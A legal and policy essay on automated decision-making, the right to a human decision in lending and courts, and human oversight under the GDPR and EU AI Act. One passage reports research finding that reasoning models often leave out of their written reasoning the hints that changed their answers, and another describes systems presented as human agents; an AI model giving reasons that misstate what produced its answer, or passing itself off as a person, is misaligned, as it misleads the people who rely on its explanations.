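The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Giving the formula or describing every step is not enough, because few people could understand either. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two interests. A country may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

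A lender that had to say what would have changed the result would have had to tell the Finnish borrower that the computer would have approved his loan if he had been a woman. He could then have complained of discrimination without seeing the formula. The method has limits, because a score may combine hundreds of variables and the lender chooses which changes to mention. But the German woman who in 2014 could learn only what data went into her score would now also learn what difference they made.

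The CNIL's recommendation *L'évaluation de la solvabilité dans le cadre de l'octroi de crédit* (May 2026) turns the judgment into practical advice. Applicants who ask should be told their score and enough to interpret it, such as the range needed to get a loan. The CNIL suggests that lenders list the main variables behind the decision or offer an online calculator in which people can change their income or expenses and see the effect. Lenders may not answer a request by repeating the general notice they gave everyone beforehand. Hamburg's 2025 fine was also about explanations, and the credit card company could have gone on refusing customers automatically if it had told them why.

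### How to tell whether a person decided

The recommendation also contains the most detailed official test of human involvement so far. Lenders who say that their employees make the decisions should be able to answer nine questions about how those employees decide.

Several of the questions concern the employee's position. He needs the authority to depart from the tool's result, and the lender should check whether his managers, the procedure or a badly designed screen discourage him from doing so. He needs at least the data the tool used and time to examine them. He should know how the tool works and where it fails, and be able to assess an applicant without it. The CNIL also wants employees to learn that people may trust such tools too much or dislike them too much.

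The tool's results should be clear and come with information that lets the employee judge them. The lender needs written rules on when an employee may set a result aside or ask the applicant for more documents. It should also record how often the final decision follows the tool's result.

The last point combines the tests from Amsterdam and Luxembourg, because a lender has to look at both what employees do and how often they disagree with the tool. The CNIL sets no minimum rate of disagreement, which seems right, because a rate of 1 per cent might mean that nobody reads the files, or that the tool is good and employees step in only when it goes wrong. A bank could find out which by adding invented applications with obviously wrong scores, and the CNIL mentions fictitious applications as one way to check the process.

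The advice is not binding, and a lender can avoid the test by admitting that its decisions are automated and relying on an exception. For the contract exception, the CNIL expects the lender to show why it cannot reasonably have an employee consider every case. It accepts that the reason may be that applicants expect a quick answer, or that the cost would be unbearable. An online lender should have little trouble showing that its applicants expect a quick answer.

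French lenders no longer need even that argument for consumer credit, because the consumer code has authorised them to decide automatically, with safeguards, since 20 November 2026. The CNIL says lenders should tell applicants as soon as they apply that they can ask for a review if the computer turns them down. During the review, applicants can explain their finances, if necessary in a remote interview. A French bank may therefore refuse a consumer loan on a score alone, which Article 2 originally forbade, as long as an employee reconsiders the case if the applicant asks.

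## Are the reasons given for the ban sound?

Supporters of the original ban have given four reasons for it. They say that a computer misses things about people that do not fit into data, that people should have a part in decisions about them, that somebody must be accountable for a decision, and that it is insulting to be judged by a machine, even if the machine is right. How much French borrowers have lost, now that a computer may refuse them a loan, depends on which of these purposes the ban was meant to serve.

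These reasons may not all justify the same rule. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide, and a rule that bars machines from certain decisions. The French rule for courts is close to the last of these, while a French borrower now has only the right to contest.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the most thorough case against a general right to a human decision. He was writing about public authorities that use computers to decide matters such as bail and benefits, and he limited his conclusion to tasks that machines can do well. He pointed out that people design every program and choose its data, so the right can only mean that a person considers the case after the program has processed it. Defenders of the ban therefore have to explain why a person must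 be involved at that stage, when other people have already shaped the result.

### What the data leave out

The French inquiry of 1975 believed that a machine would always miss some nuances of a human situation. This justifies a ban only if a fair decision must take account of everything that matters about a person, some of what matters is impossible to record, and a human decision-maker is likely to notice it.

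The claim about recording is the weakest. A man who tells a bank employee that his late payments began with his divorce could type the same words into a form, and a language model can now read them. There may be something he cannot put into words, but an employee who works from a file will not learn that either.

The argument is stronger if it concerns facts that nobody thought to record. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will predict more accurately than the formula. A designer would leave out broken legs because they are so rare, and might for the same reason leave out the hospital stay that made a claimant miss his appointments.

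People who may overrule a formula tend to do so even when they know of no exceptional fact that it missed. Huq cites two studies of probation officers who could change the results of a risk assessment tool, and in both the changes made the predictions less accurate. He also cites an estimate by Richard Berk and two colleagues that, in domestic violence cases, letting a program decide whom to release could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. Other researchers dispute that anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

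American federal judges provide a larger example. Until 2005 they had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang compared sentences before and after the change and found that the differences between judges had doubled, and that a defendant could get six months more for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. These problems are much larger than those Thyraud had conceded to the French Senate.

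The sentencing figures are better evidence of inconsistency than of error, since guidelines that gave everyone too long a sentence would still be consistent. Huq accepts that the old system had faults. The probation studies do measure error, but they concern officers who changed a score on their own judgment. Article 22 mostly concerns people who bring a new fact to a reviewer, so the evidence may not apply to them.

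Still, anyone who defends the ban only because people notice more than machines has to accept the opposite rule wherever machines notice more. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, accepts this, arguing that the law should sometimes create a duty to use AI and, under certain circumstances, prohibit human intervention. A commentary on Huq's article, The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. That preference can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes because residents objected, and the people who took over found far fewer. The program assessed pipes, not residents, so accuracy was nearly all that mattered.

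Huq also answers the broken-leg example by arguing that if a program overlooks something relevant, its designers should add it for everyone, and that reviewing cases one at a time may delay this. But designers have to learn of the omission from somebody, and a claimant who complains to a person with the authority to listen is an obvious source. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose faults.

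Huq also makes an exception that brings him closer to the French Parliament than his conclusion suggests. He would not let machines make decisions with an ethical component, and in 2020 he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. A burglar's sentence depends partly on what he deserves and partly on what he is likely to do next. Huq would leave the prediction to the machine, but his exception means that a person has to decide what the burglar deserves. Many other decisions that "assess human conduct", in the words of the 1978 Act, have the same two parts.

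### Other people's conduct

The Finnish borrower complained more specifically that the lender judged him by what other people had done. Huq explains the difference this makes with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now, and so does a friend who has just walked past and seen it. If the screen is actually another colour, the owner is just unlucky, but the friend's eyesight is probably at fault. Her belief depends on the screen itself, while the owner would believe the same thing whatever colour it was.

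The lender's opinion of the Finnish man was like the owner's belief. He had no bad credit record, so he would have got the same points for his sex and mother tongue whether he was careful with money or not.

Huq thinks such evidence is a poor basis for blaming someone for a past act, because punishment does not deter people if it falls on them regardless of what they did. But he says the individual cannot complain about this, because deterrence is the state's interest. That seems wrong, since an innocent person also has an interest in punishment depending on what he did. Huq sees no objection to using group statistics for predictions, since states already rely on them when they make people wear seat belts or vaccinate schoolchildren. But seat belt rules apply to everyone in a car, whereas a credit score based on group statistics is used to deny loans to particular people.

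This complaint is sound, but it is about the lender's choice of facts rather than the use of a machine. A loan officer who distrusts young men does the same thing, and a program can instead use a man's own payment history. The remedy is to restrict what goes into the score, as the Finnish tribunal did.

### A chance to be heard

The European Commission argued in 1990 that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. A computer that decides from existing records doesn't let them take part, so on this view they should not have to accept the result. Taking part might be valuable for its own sake, or because people know things about their own case.

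Huq doubts that the law attaches much value to participation for its own sake. Accused people usually speak through a lawyer, and those who defend themselves have to follow rules they may not understand. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing each of them. He also suspects that a defendant baffled by a criminal court feels at least as shut out as someone baffled by an algorithm. These examples do not quite answer the Commission's concern about influence, because a defendant who instructs a lawyer influences the outcome.

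Huq's objection to giving people a hearing for the sake of accuracy is harder to answer. A background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, but Huq also imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" who was rightly refused and appeals anyway. He argues that appeals will come from people with the time and education to make them, whether or not they have a good case, and that a reviewer cannot easily tell a true story from an invented one. Some people like Elizabeth will therefore win, which leaves less for needier claimants, and in a bail case someone wrongly released may hurt somebody. Huq calls safeguards that cause more mistakes than they prevent "undue process".

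How often this happens depends on the kind of fact in dispute. A reviewer can quickly check whether a claimant was in hospital on a given day, but it is much harder to check whether a defendant has changed his ways. The American law on computer matching deals with facts that are easier to check, which may be why Congress could require officials to verify them.

Huq also says that a mistake does not by itself wrong Catherine Taylor. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so society already tolerates some wrongful convictions. But courts tolerate mistakes they cannot identify, and a convicted person can usually appeal. Refusing to look at a mistake the victim has pointed out is harder to defend.

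The argument from participation is therefore good, but it supports a hearing rather than a ban, because it is fully satisfied once the applicant has influenced the decision. The hearing may not even require a human listener. If a language model reads the divorced man's account and raises his score, he has influenced the result. The wording of the revised Convention 108 does not clearly exclude a hearing by machine, whereas the GDPR's rule for contracts does.

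### Somebody to answer for the decision

Thyraud, and later the Commission, feared that officials would hide behind the computer. Someone should give reasons for a decision that may take away a person's home, and take the blame if those reasons are bad. A computer cannot take blame and an official who only passes on its answer will not, so a person should make the decision.

Hans Peter Bull answered in 1964 that the authority is the author, because it programmed the machine. Huq develops this idea, arguing that people supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose what to predict and which data to use. Because these reasons are fixed in code, officials may find it harder to tamper with them afterwards. He adds that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

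The designers' reasons, however, justify a general policy. If a man asks why appointments he missed while in hospital counted against him, somebody must look at his case before the authority can answer.

An authority could also have a chatbot give its reasons. Pasquale (2025) considers this possibility in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, a response to Yee-Fui Ng's book on automated government decisions. Pasquale argues that demanding reasons for automated decisions is not enough, and that in many cases the law should require human reasoners to state them in response to people's arguments. This requirement is right if reasons are worth having because someone stands behind them. A program can write a fluent defence of almost any refusal, so an authority could send one to every claimant without any employee believing it.

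A human official can also sign reasons she does not believe. As Huq points out, other people's minds are about as hard to see into as a machine-learning model, and judges cannot always explain how they reached a conclusion. But an official who signs a bad reason can be taken to court or lose her job. Courts could also hold an authority to the reasons its program gives, but no individual would then risk a penalty.

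All this supports a rule that a named person must be able to explain the decision and change it. In most cases, that person can do so after the claimant complains. The case for having a person decide before any complaint is stronger where the decision involves interpreting the law, because otherwise a programmer has interpreted the law for every claimant.

### The insult

The argument from dignity does not depend on the machine making mistakes. Bygrave thought the insult of being judged by a machine could count as a significant effect under the 1995 Directive, and pointed out that people could probably claim compensation under the Directive for immaterial harm. On his account, the insult might be enough at least if the person had no reason to expect a machine's judgment or the organisation could not reasonably justify it. The person's own feelings matter, but a considerable number of other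 people must find them reasonable.

Bygrave also saw in the Commission's remarks a fear that organisations would give the image of a person in their records more authority than the person himself, although that image is sparse and often misleading. This is a separate complaint, about error.

Bygrave's conditions are sensible, and they make the insult a weak basis for a permanent ban. An insult that depends on what people reasonably expect will fade as they get used to automatic refusals. If a good justification removes the insult, a lender may have one when its program treats applicants more fairly than its employees did. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now will seem sensible to the next generation.

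He also denies that people treat each other with more respect than machines do. A benefit claimant who may have to describe her failings to a hurried official who dislikes her might prefer a computer. His evidence is slight. He mentions that users of Woebot, a program that offers a kind of therapy, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, but Woebot does not decide whether they get benefits. Some claimants would probably feel humiliated by the official and others by the computer, which is a good argument for letting each of them choose.

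German lawyers make the stronger claim that the state violates human dignity if it treats a person as a thing. Huq notes that the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this idea in 2006 to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. The principle fits that case well, since the passengers would have been killed to protect other people. It is harder to apply to lending, because a bank also uses its customers to make money when employees read every application. Huq finds "dignity" too vague to decide such cases, which is a fair complaint about loans.

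### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, looked for a defence of human judgment that would still hold as machines improved. They thought it plausible that people still catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but expected that argument to weaken.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment, so that the roles could always be reversed. A juror who convicts a man knows that she might one day be the defendant, and this makes the verdict an act of self-government. On this view, a computer should not give the verdict, however accurate it is, until computers can also be defendants.

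Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected this with mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program could shorten one prison sentence in a hundred, but presumably they would not call that mercy, because the program could not imagine itself in the prisoner's place.

Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for the right, arguing that nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant with no right to mercy may still have a right to a judge capable of it.

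Other objections are stronger. If it matters that judge and defendant could exchange roles because this makes judges careful and humane, a machine that was reliably careful and humane might do as well. The exchange is also rather theoretical, since a judge is very unlikely to be tried for burglary. And the legislators who adopt a sentencing program and the engineers who write it could be sentenced by it too. Answering this last objection requires explaining why the person who applies a rule to a defendant must be subject to it, and not only the people who made it. Part of the answer is that only someone with the individual case in front of her can show mercy.

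Brennan-Marquez and Henderson probably offer the best available reason to keep a machine from replacing a judge or jury, because it does not weaken as machines improve. But it does not justify the 1978 Act's requirement that a judge ignore a computer's estimate, since a judge who reads the estimate remains as vulnerable as before. It also does not easily extend to banks, because lending to a customer is not an act of self-government.

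More recent writers differ on how far a right to a human decision should extend. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, argues for a right confined to trials. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes the broader claim that a right to a human decision is among the digital rights now becoming human rights, and notes that this is controversial. The broader right would need a justification that also applied outside trials, for example to a refused loan.

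### The clerk with the points table

Suppose the Finnish lender had used a clerk instead of a computer. The clerk adds up the same points from a printed table and cannot depart from the total. She takes no more about the applicant into account than the program did, and he has no more chance to tell her his income. If he complains, she can say that she followed the table. He may well find it just as insulting to be reduced to a number.

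Nearly every reason for the ban therefore also applies to a clerk who cannot change an applicant's points total. West Germany's Federal Labour Court recognised this when it dealt with employers who used points to choose which workers to make redundant. The argument about reversible roles is the exception, since the clerk may need a loan herself one day. But her sympathy can help the applicant only if she has some discretion over the total.

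A law aimed only at computers has to rely on practical differences between computer and human decisions, and there are a few. Computers can judge millions of people cheaply, and Huq accepts that a right to a human decision would slow an institution down. Whether the delay is desirable depends on what the institution does. He thinks there may be a case for slowing down the use of armed drones, but slowing down a lender would mostly make loans later or more expensive.

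A computer also repeats its mistakes. A careless clerk harms only her own customers, while a faulty score can harm applicants at every lender that uses it. If most lenders buy the same score, a refused applicant has few other places to borrow. This is a reason to treat SCHUFA differently from a clerk. But an engineer can correct a faulty score for everyone at once, while a bank may have to retrain hundreds of clerks.

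The French inquiry also worried that computers would strengthen institutions that were already powerful. Huq shares the worry but doubts that individuals can change much by each invoking a right separately. He points out that the state has largely avoided the constraints of the rights American criminal defendants have gained over half a century.

### A right to a good machine

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not have learned from flawed data and must meet the common standards of its industry. He leaves open what the program would need in order to satisfy the requirements of fair procedure, privacy and equality. Regulators could enforce much of this by auditing programs, which would protect people who never complain.

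The industry standard would not have helped the Finnish borrower, since the ombudsman believed other lenders used similar scoring. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, a fifth of the people it rates at a 20 per cent risk fail to repay. The Finnish score could also have been calibrated, if men did fall behind more often than women.

Equality is also hard to define. Huq notes that the common measures of a bail program's mistakes cannot all be equal across groups at once, so making the program fairer by one measure makes it less fair by another. Human judges have the same problem and make more mistakes in total.

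Audits and human review could work together, although Huq worries that review takes resources away from testing. An audit can show that a program is too hard on men, and the lender can then change it for all of them. But an audit of the Finnish program would not have shown what this man earned, because the application had no question about it.

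## Did its authors foresee the problems of handing judgment to AI?

The French rule's drafters were mostly right about the people who use computers. They expected officials to defer to a machine's result and power to pass to whoever built the machine. They were often wrong about computers themselves. They thought of a program as a set of rules somebody had written, and did not expect programs that hold conversations, judge some things better than people do, or advise anyone who asks.

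### Do people defer to the machine?

The 1975 inquiry thought that officials would trust the computer because of its reputation for making no mistakes, but it gave no example. Jones begins her article with a later case, in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. On her account, the ship's automated radar system first identified the plane as an enemy, and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. The navy's investigators, however, concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that its recordings showed the plane climbing while crew members reported a descent. Because the case is disputed, experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a computer's judgment.

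Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays after showing them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists may be more careful at work, but the drop is very large.

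A language model can have a similar effect, even on doctors who have learned to check it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others.

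The sample was small and the model is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this could make deference worse, since a doctor who has found the last hundred recommendations correct has little reason to check the next one.

Neither experiment shows that people trust a machine more than they would trust a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands. They gave people the same prediction about a teacher's performance, but told some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. In experiments with 605 and 904 participants, and then with 1,345 civil servants, they found that people deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second experiment, people followed the advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm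 or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

The inquiry therefore seems to have been right that people defer to machines, but less right about why. A loan officer may defer just as readily to a colleague in the risk department, and Article 22 does not protect the borrower from that.

People are better at resisting a program's mistakes when they have information that the program lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard the caller's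 account and could look up the family's records. Loan officers who see only the score and the form it is based on have much less information.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The inquiry warned that power passes to the people who build a model, and this still applies when a bank buys a credit score whose calculation it cannot examine. But the inquiry assumed that the specialists themselves understood the model. It wanted organisations to archive the steps of their processing wherever the results had appreciable consequences, because it saw these steps as "la traduction informatique de raisonnements logiques" (the translation of logical reasoning into computer form). Computer specialists had objected that programs were too numerous and changed too often to keep, but nobody seems to have raised the possibility that a program might not contain any reasoning to translate.

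In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave explains how machine learning differs from older expert systems. Programmers give the computer examples, and it adjusts itself until its predictions fit them. It finds correlations that people ordinarily could not see in very large amounts of data, but a correlation does not show why two things go together.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a system that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Such patients had done better than others in the records it learned from, because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them much better care. A hospital that sent them home on the system's advice would have killed some of them. The system had inferred that asthma protects people from pneumonia, a rule no specialist would have written. The researchers comparing several models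 noticed the rule only because one of the models listed its rules in readable form.

The inquiry had said that a computer has "no capacity for astonishment", and this case supports that claim. It also weakens one of the inquiry's remedies, a duty on builders to disclose everything they know. An organisation can archive a trained model and its training data, and an expert can use them to rerun a disputed decision. But the builders did not do the reasoning behind that decision, so they cannot disclose it, and what they do know may not help a reviewer much.

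These changes have not affected every office. Writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, Bygrave thought that few automated decision systems used machine learning. A program that calculates pensions under a fixed statute, for example, leaves no room for it. The 1975 view of programs probably still fits much of what governments automate, but it fits lending and recruitment less and less.

### Scores for offenders

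Jacques Thyraud, who warned the French Senate about American "crime coefficients", correctly predicted that there would be more of them. A commercial program called COMPAS produced the risk score in the Loomis case.

Thyraud may have expected such scores to be more impressive than they are. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people recruited through an online advertisement who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice. The participants read a few facts about each defendant, such as age and previous convictions, and guessed whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and groups of participants 67 per cent. The programs that Huq discusses did better. But a judge who sees a COMPAS score has no obvious way of knowing that a few strangers could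 have done as well, so Thyraud's fear of undeserved authority still holds.

European law now has a rule very close to his. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality. It repeats two terms from the French Act of 1978, "profile" and "personality", but it also contains the word "solely", which the French Parliament had struck out for courts. Article 5 is therefore closer to the government's 1976 bill, because it doesn't cover programs that also use facts linked to a crime.

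### Machines that talk

The French texts assume that a citizen can always tell a computer from an official, although Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had already shown in the 1960s that people will confide in a computer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call it "skeuomorphic humanity" when a process seems to involve a person but a machine has full control, after designers' habit of giving new objects the look of old ones. They expect companies and state agencies to make their systems seem human because some people dislike dealing with a machine. People then misunderstand what they are facing and lose a meaningful opportunity to contest the decision.

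Suppose a man writes to his bank after being refused a loan and gets a polite reply from "Anna", who mentions his divorce and says she is sorry that the answer is still no. Even if Anna is a language model, he may think a person has reconsidered his case and give up. Article 50 of the AI Act now requires designers of such systems to make sure people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

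Conversational AI also changes the right to an explanation. The drafters of Article 3 of the 1978 Act could assume that an engineer would find a computer's reasoning in the program. A language model can write out its reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to test questions and looking at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

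Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may report their reasoning more accurately. Even so, a lender that is asked for reasons should not get them by asking the model. Changing one fact at a time and checking whether the result changes is safer, and is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone contract case.

### Advice that people ask for

The inquiry came close to foreseeing how people would reach an AI system. It proposed that the state help to offer as many people as possible fairly cheap terminals connected to powerful computing centres, so that ordinary people and associations could run their own calculations and check those that others used against them. A borrower who now asks a chatbot whether a bank's refusal letter makes sense is doing the kind of checking the proposal was meant to allow.

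The inquiry did not expect people to ask a computer what they themselves should do. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband is relying on a machine to judge a human situation, which the inquiry called an abdication. But the rule protects people only from decisions that others make about them, so it does not apply to her. A law that stopped her would interfere with the freedom it was meant to protect.

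Such advice does influence people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave 767 Americans a moral dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five. Each participant first read an argument from ChatGPT, which had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The participants' judgments moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said they would have reached the same judgment without it. The participants had not asked for the advice, and their choice had no consequences, so the experiment may understate or overstate the influence of such advice in everyday life.

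### Decisions that pass through many programs

The 1975 inquiry understood that one program's output becomes another's input. It also warned that complicated operations combine computerised phases with others, and that regulating the computerised phases in isolation would be absurd. Yet Article 2 of the 1978 Act treats a decision as if somebody made it at a single moment. The SCHUFA case, in which the process began with a credit agency and ended with a bank, was already hard to fit that description.

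AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps and use other programs to carry them out, will make it harder to identify a decision and who made it. Suppose a bank's agent sends a loan application to another company's fraud checker. The checker marks the applicant's address as unusual, so the agent emails him for another document and closes the file when he doesn't reply within two days. No person or program has refused the loan. A court could still find a decision here, because the Court of Justice reads the word broadly, but the applicant would have to work out whether the bank, the fraud checker or the supplier of a model they both use had made it.

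Legislators are aware of part of this problem. The European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 rewrote Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers companies along the AI value chain. A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This helps the companies understand each other's products, but the applicant is not a party to the agreement. The regulation also lists codes for bodies that certify AI systems. Expert systems have their own code, while "Agentic AI" appears under other emerging technologies.

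### The nuances that would always escape

The inquiry's boldest prediction was that feeling, morality and *l'esprit de finesse* would always be foreign to computers. Medical diagnosis is a good test of part of it, since experienced doctors seem to rely on this kind of understanding. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming the illness. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

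The system had to judge what was worth finding out, which is much more than sorting people into categories. This is strong evidence against the view that computers can only combine yes and no in ways too crude for a human case. The result on emergency cases is more telling, because a general physician would normally send the very hard cases to a specialist.

But each case in the study had a correct diagnosis that the researchers could mark answers against. Whether a borrower will repay also has a correct answer, although nobody knows it until later, so the study makes it more plausible that a machine could judge loans better than an employee. It gives little evidence about how well a machine could decide how many years a burglar deserves, because there is no correct answer to mark against. The study also didn't require anyone to find out what a frightened patient was leaving out, or to persuade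 him to accept treatment.

Dillon and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The study measured what readers think of written advice, and they may prefer a fluent answer even if it isn't right. Still, a reader in 1975 would have expected the columnist to be rated much higher.

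The claim that a computer cannot notice what matters about a person now looks wrong, at least where somebody can put the facts into words. A computer may be unable to feel anything, but people who object to computer judges for that reason have to explain why a judge should feel something, which is the question about mercy that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson raised.

### Does a person in the process cure the problem?

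All versions of the rule assume that a decision improves, or at least becomes acceptable, once a person takes part in it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering slogan that "men are better at" some tasks and "machines are better at" others. Lawmakers notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to make up for it, forgetting that the two together form a new system with faults that neither has alone. The radiologists who were right only 20 per cent of the time when the computer misled them showed one such fault.

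Adding a person can also reduce accuracy. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors a set of cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it, 76 per cent against 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had it evidently did not know when to rely on its answers.

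Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a wider pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pools 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when people alone were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. If this pattern holds, a human reviewer helps least in tasks that machines now do better than people. The legislators of the 1970s did not expect any such tasks to involve judgment.

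People and machines can work well together. Jones recalls a 2005 online chess tournament that two American amateurs won with the help of computers, ahead of grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at working with their computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom adds anything, so a good partnership may not last.

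A reviewer can also lack real control. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots tried to override the software and failed. Office workers can face a milder version of this problem. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Panoptykon attributed this to lack of time, fear of superiors and belief in the computer's objectivity. The first two reasons would also have discouraged clerks from changing a result taken from a paper table.

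Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what role the person should play in a decision. They list nine, which include correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. An employee who is there to catch errors needs information that the program lacks, while one who is there to take responsibility needs the power to change the result and something to lose if it is wrong. If a bank gives one employee all nine roles and two minutes per file, that employee will probably fill none of them. Crootof and colleagues find that railways and nuclear power have better rules for people who work with machines. They would regulate the technology, the people and the organisation together.

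### What the AI Act requires

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act is better, though it has some of the same weaknesses. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or decide on public benefits.

Article 14 requires the designers of a high-risk system to make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The 1975 inquiry raised this concern in a few lines about an infallible machine, and it is now part of a design requirement. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary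 competence, training, authority and support, a duty that the 2021 draft lacked.

Awareness is the weakest part of this, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after spending 20 hours on an AI course. The July 2026 amendment also softened the general duty to train staff. Under the new Article 4, organisations must take measures to support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

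If an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation is tied to solely automated decisions, but Article 86 also applies when an employee decides with a system's help. It thus brings back much of Article 3 of the French Act of 1978. It goes further in one respect, because the main elements of the decision should include the employee's reasons as well as the basis for the system's output.

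The two articles apply from different dates. The July amendment, which is separate from the proposed reform of the GDPR, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its finding that technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates.

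| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Article 5: ban on predicting crime solely from a profile or personality | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86: right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14: oversight of systems for credit, hiring, benefits and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: oversight of AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

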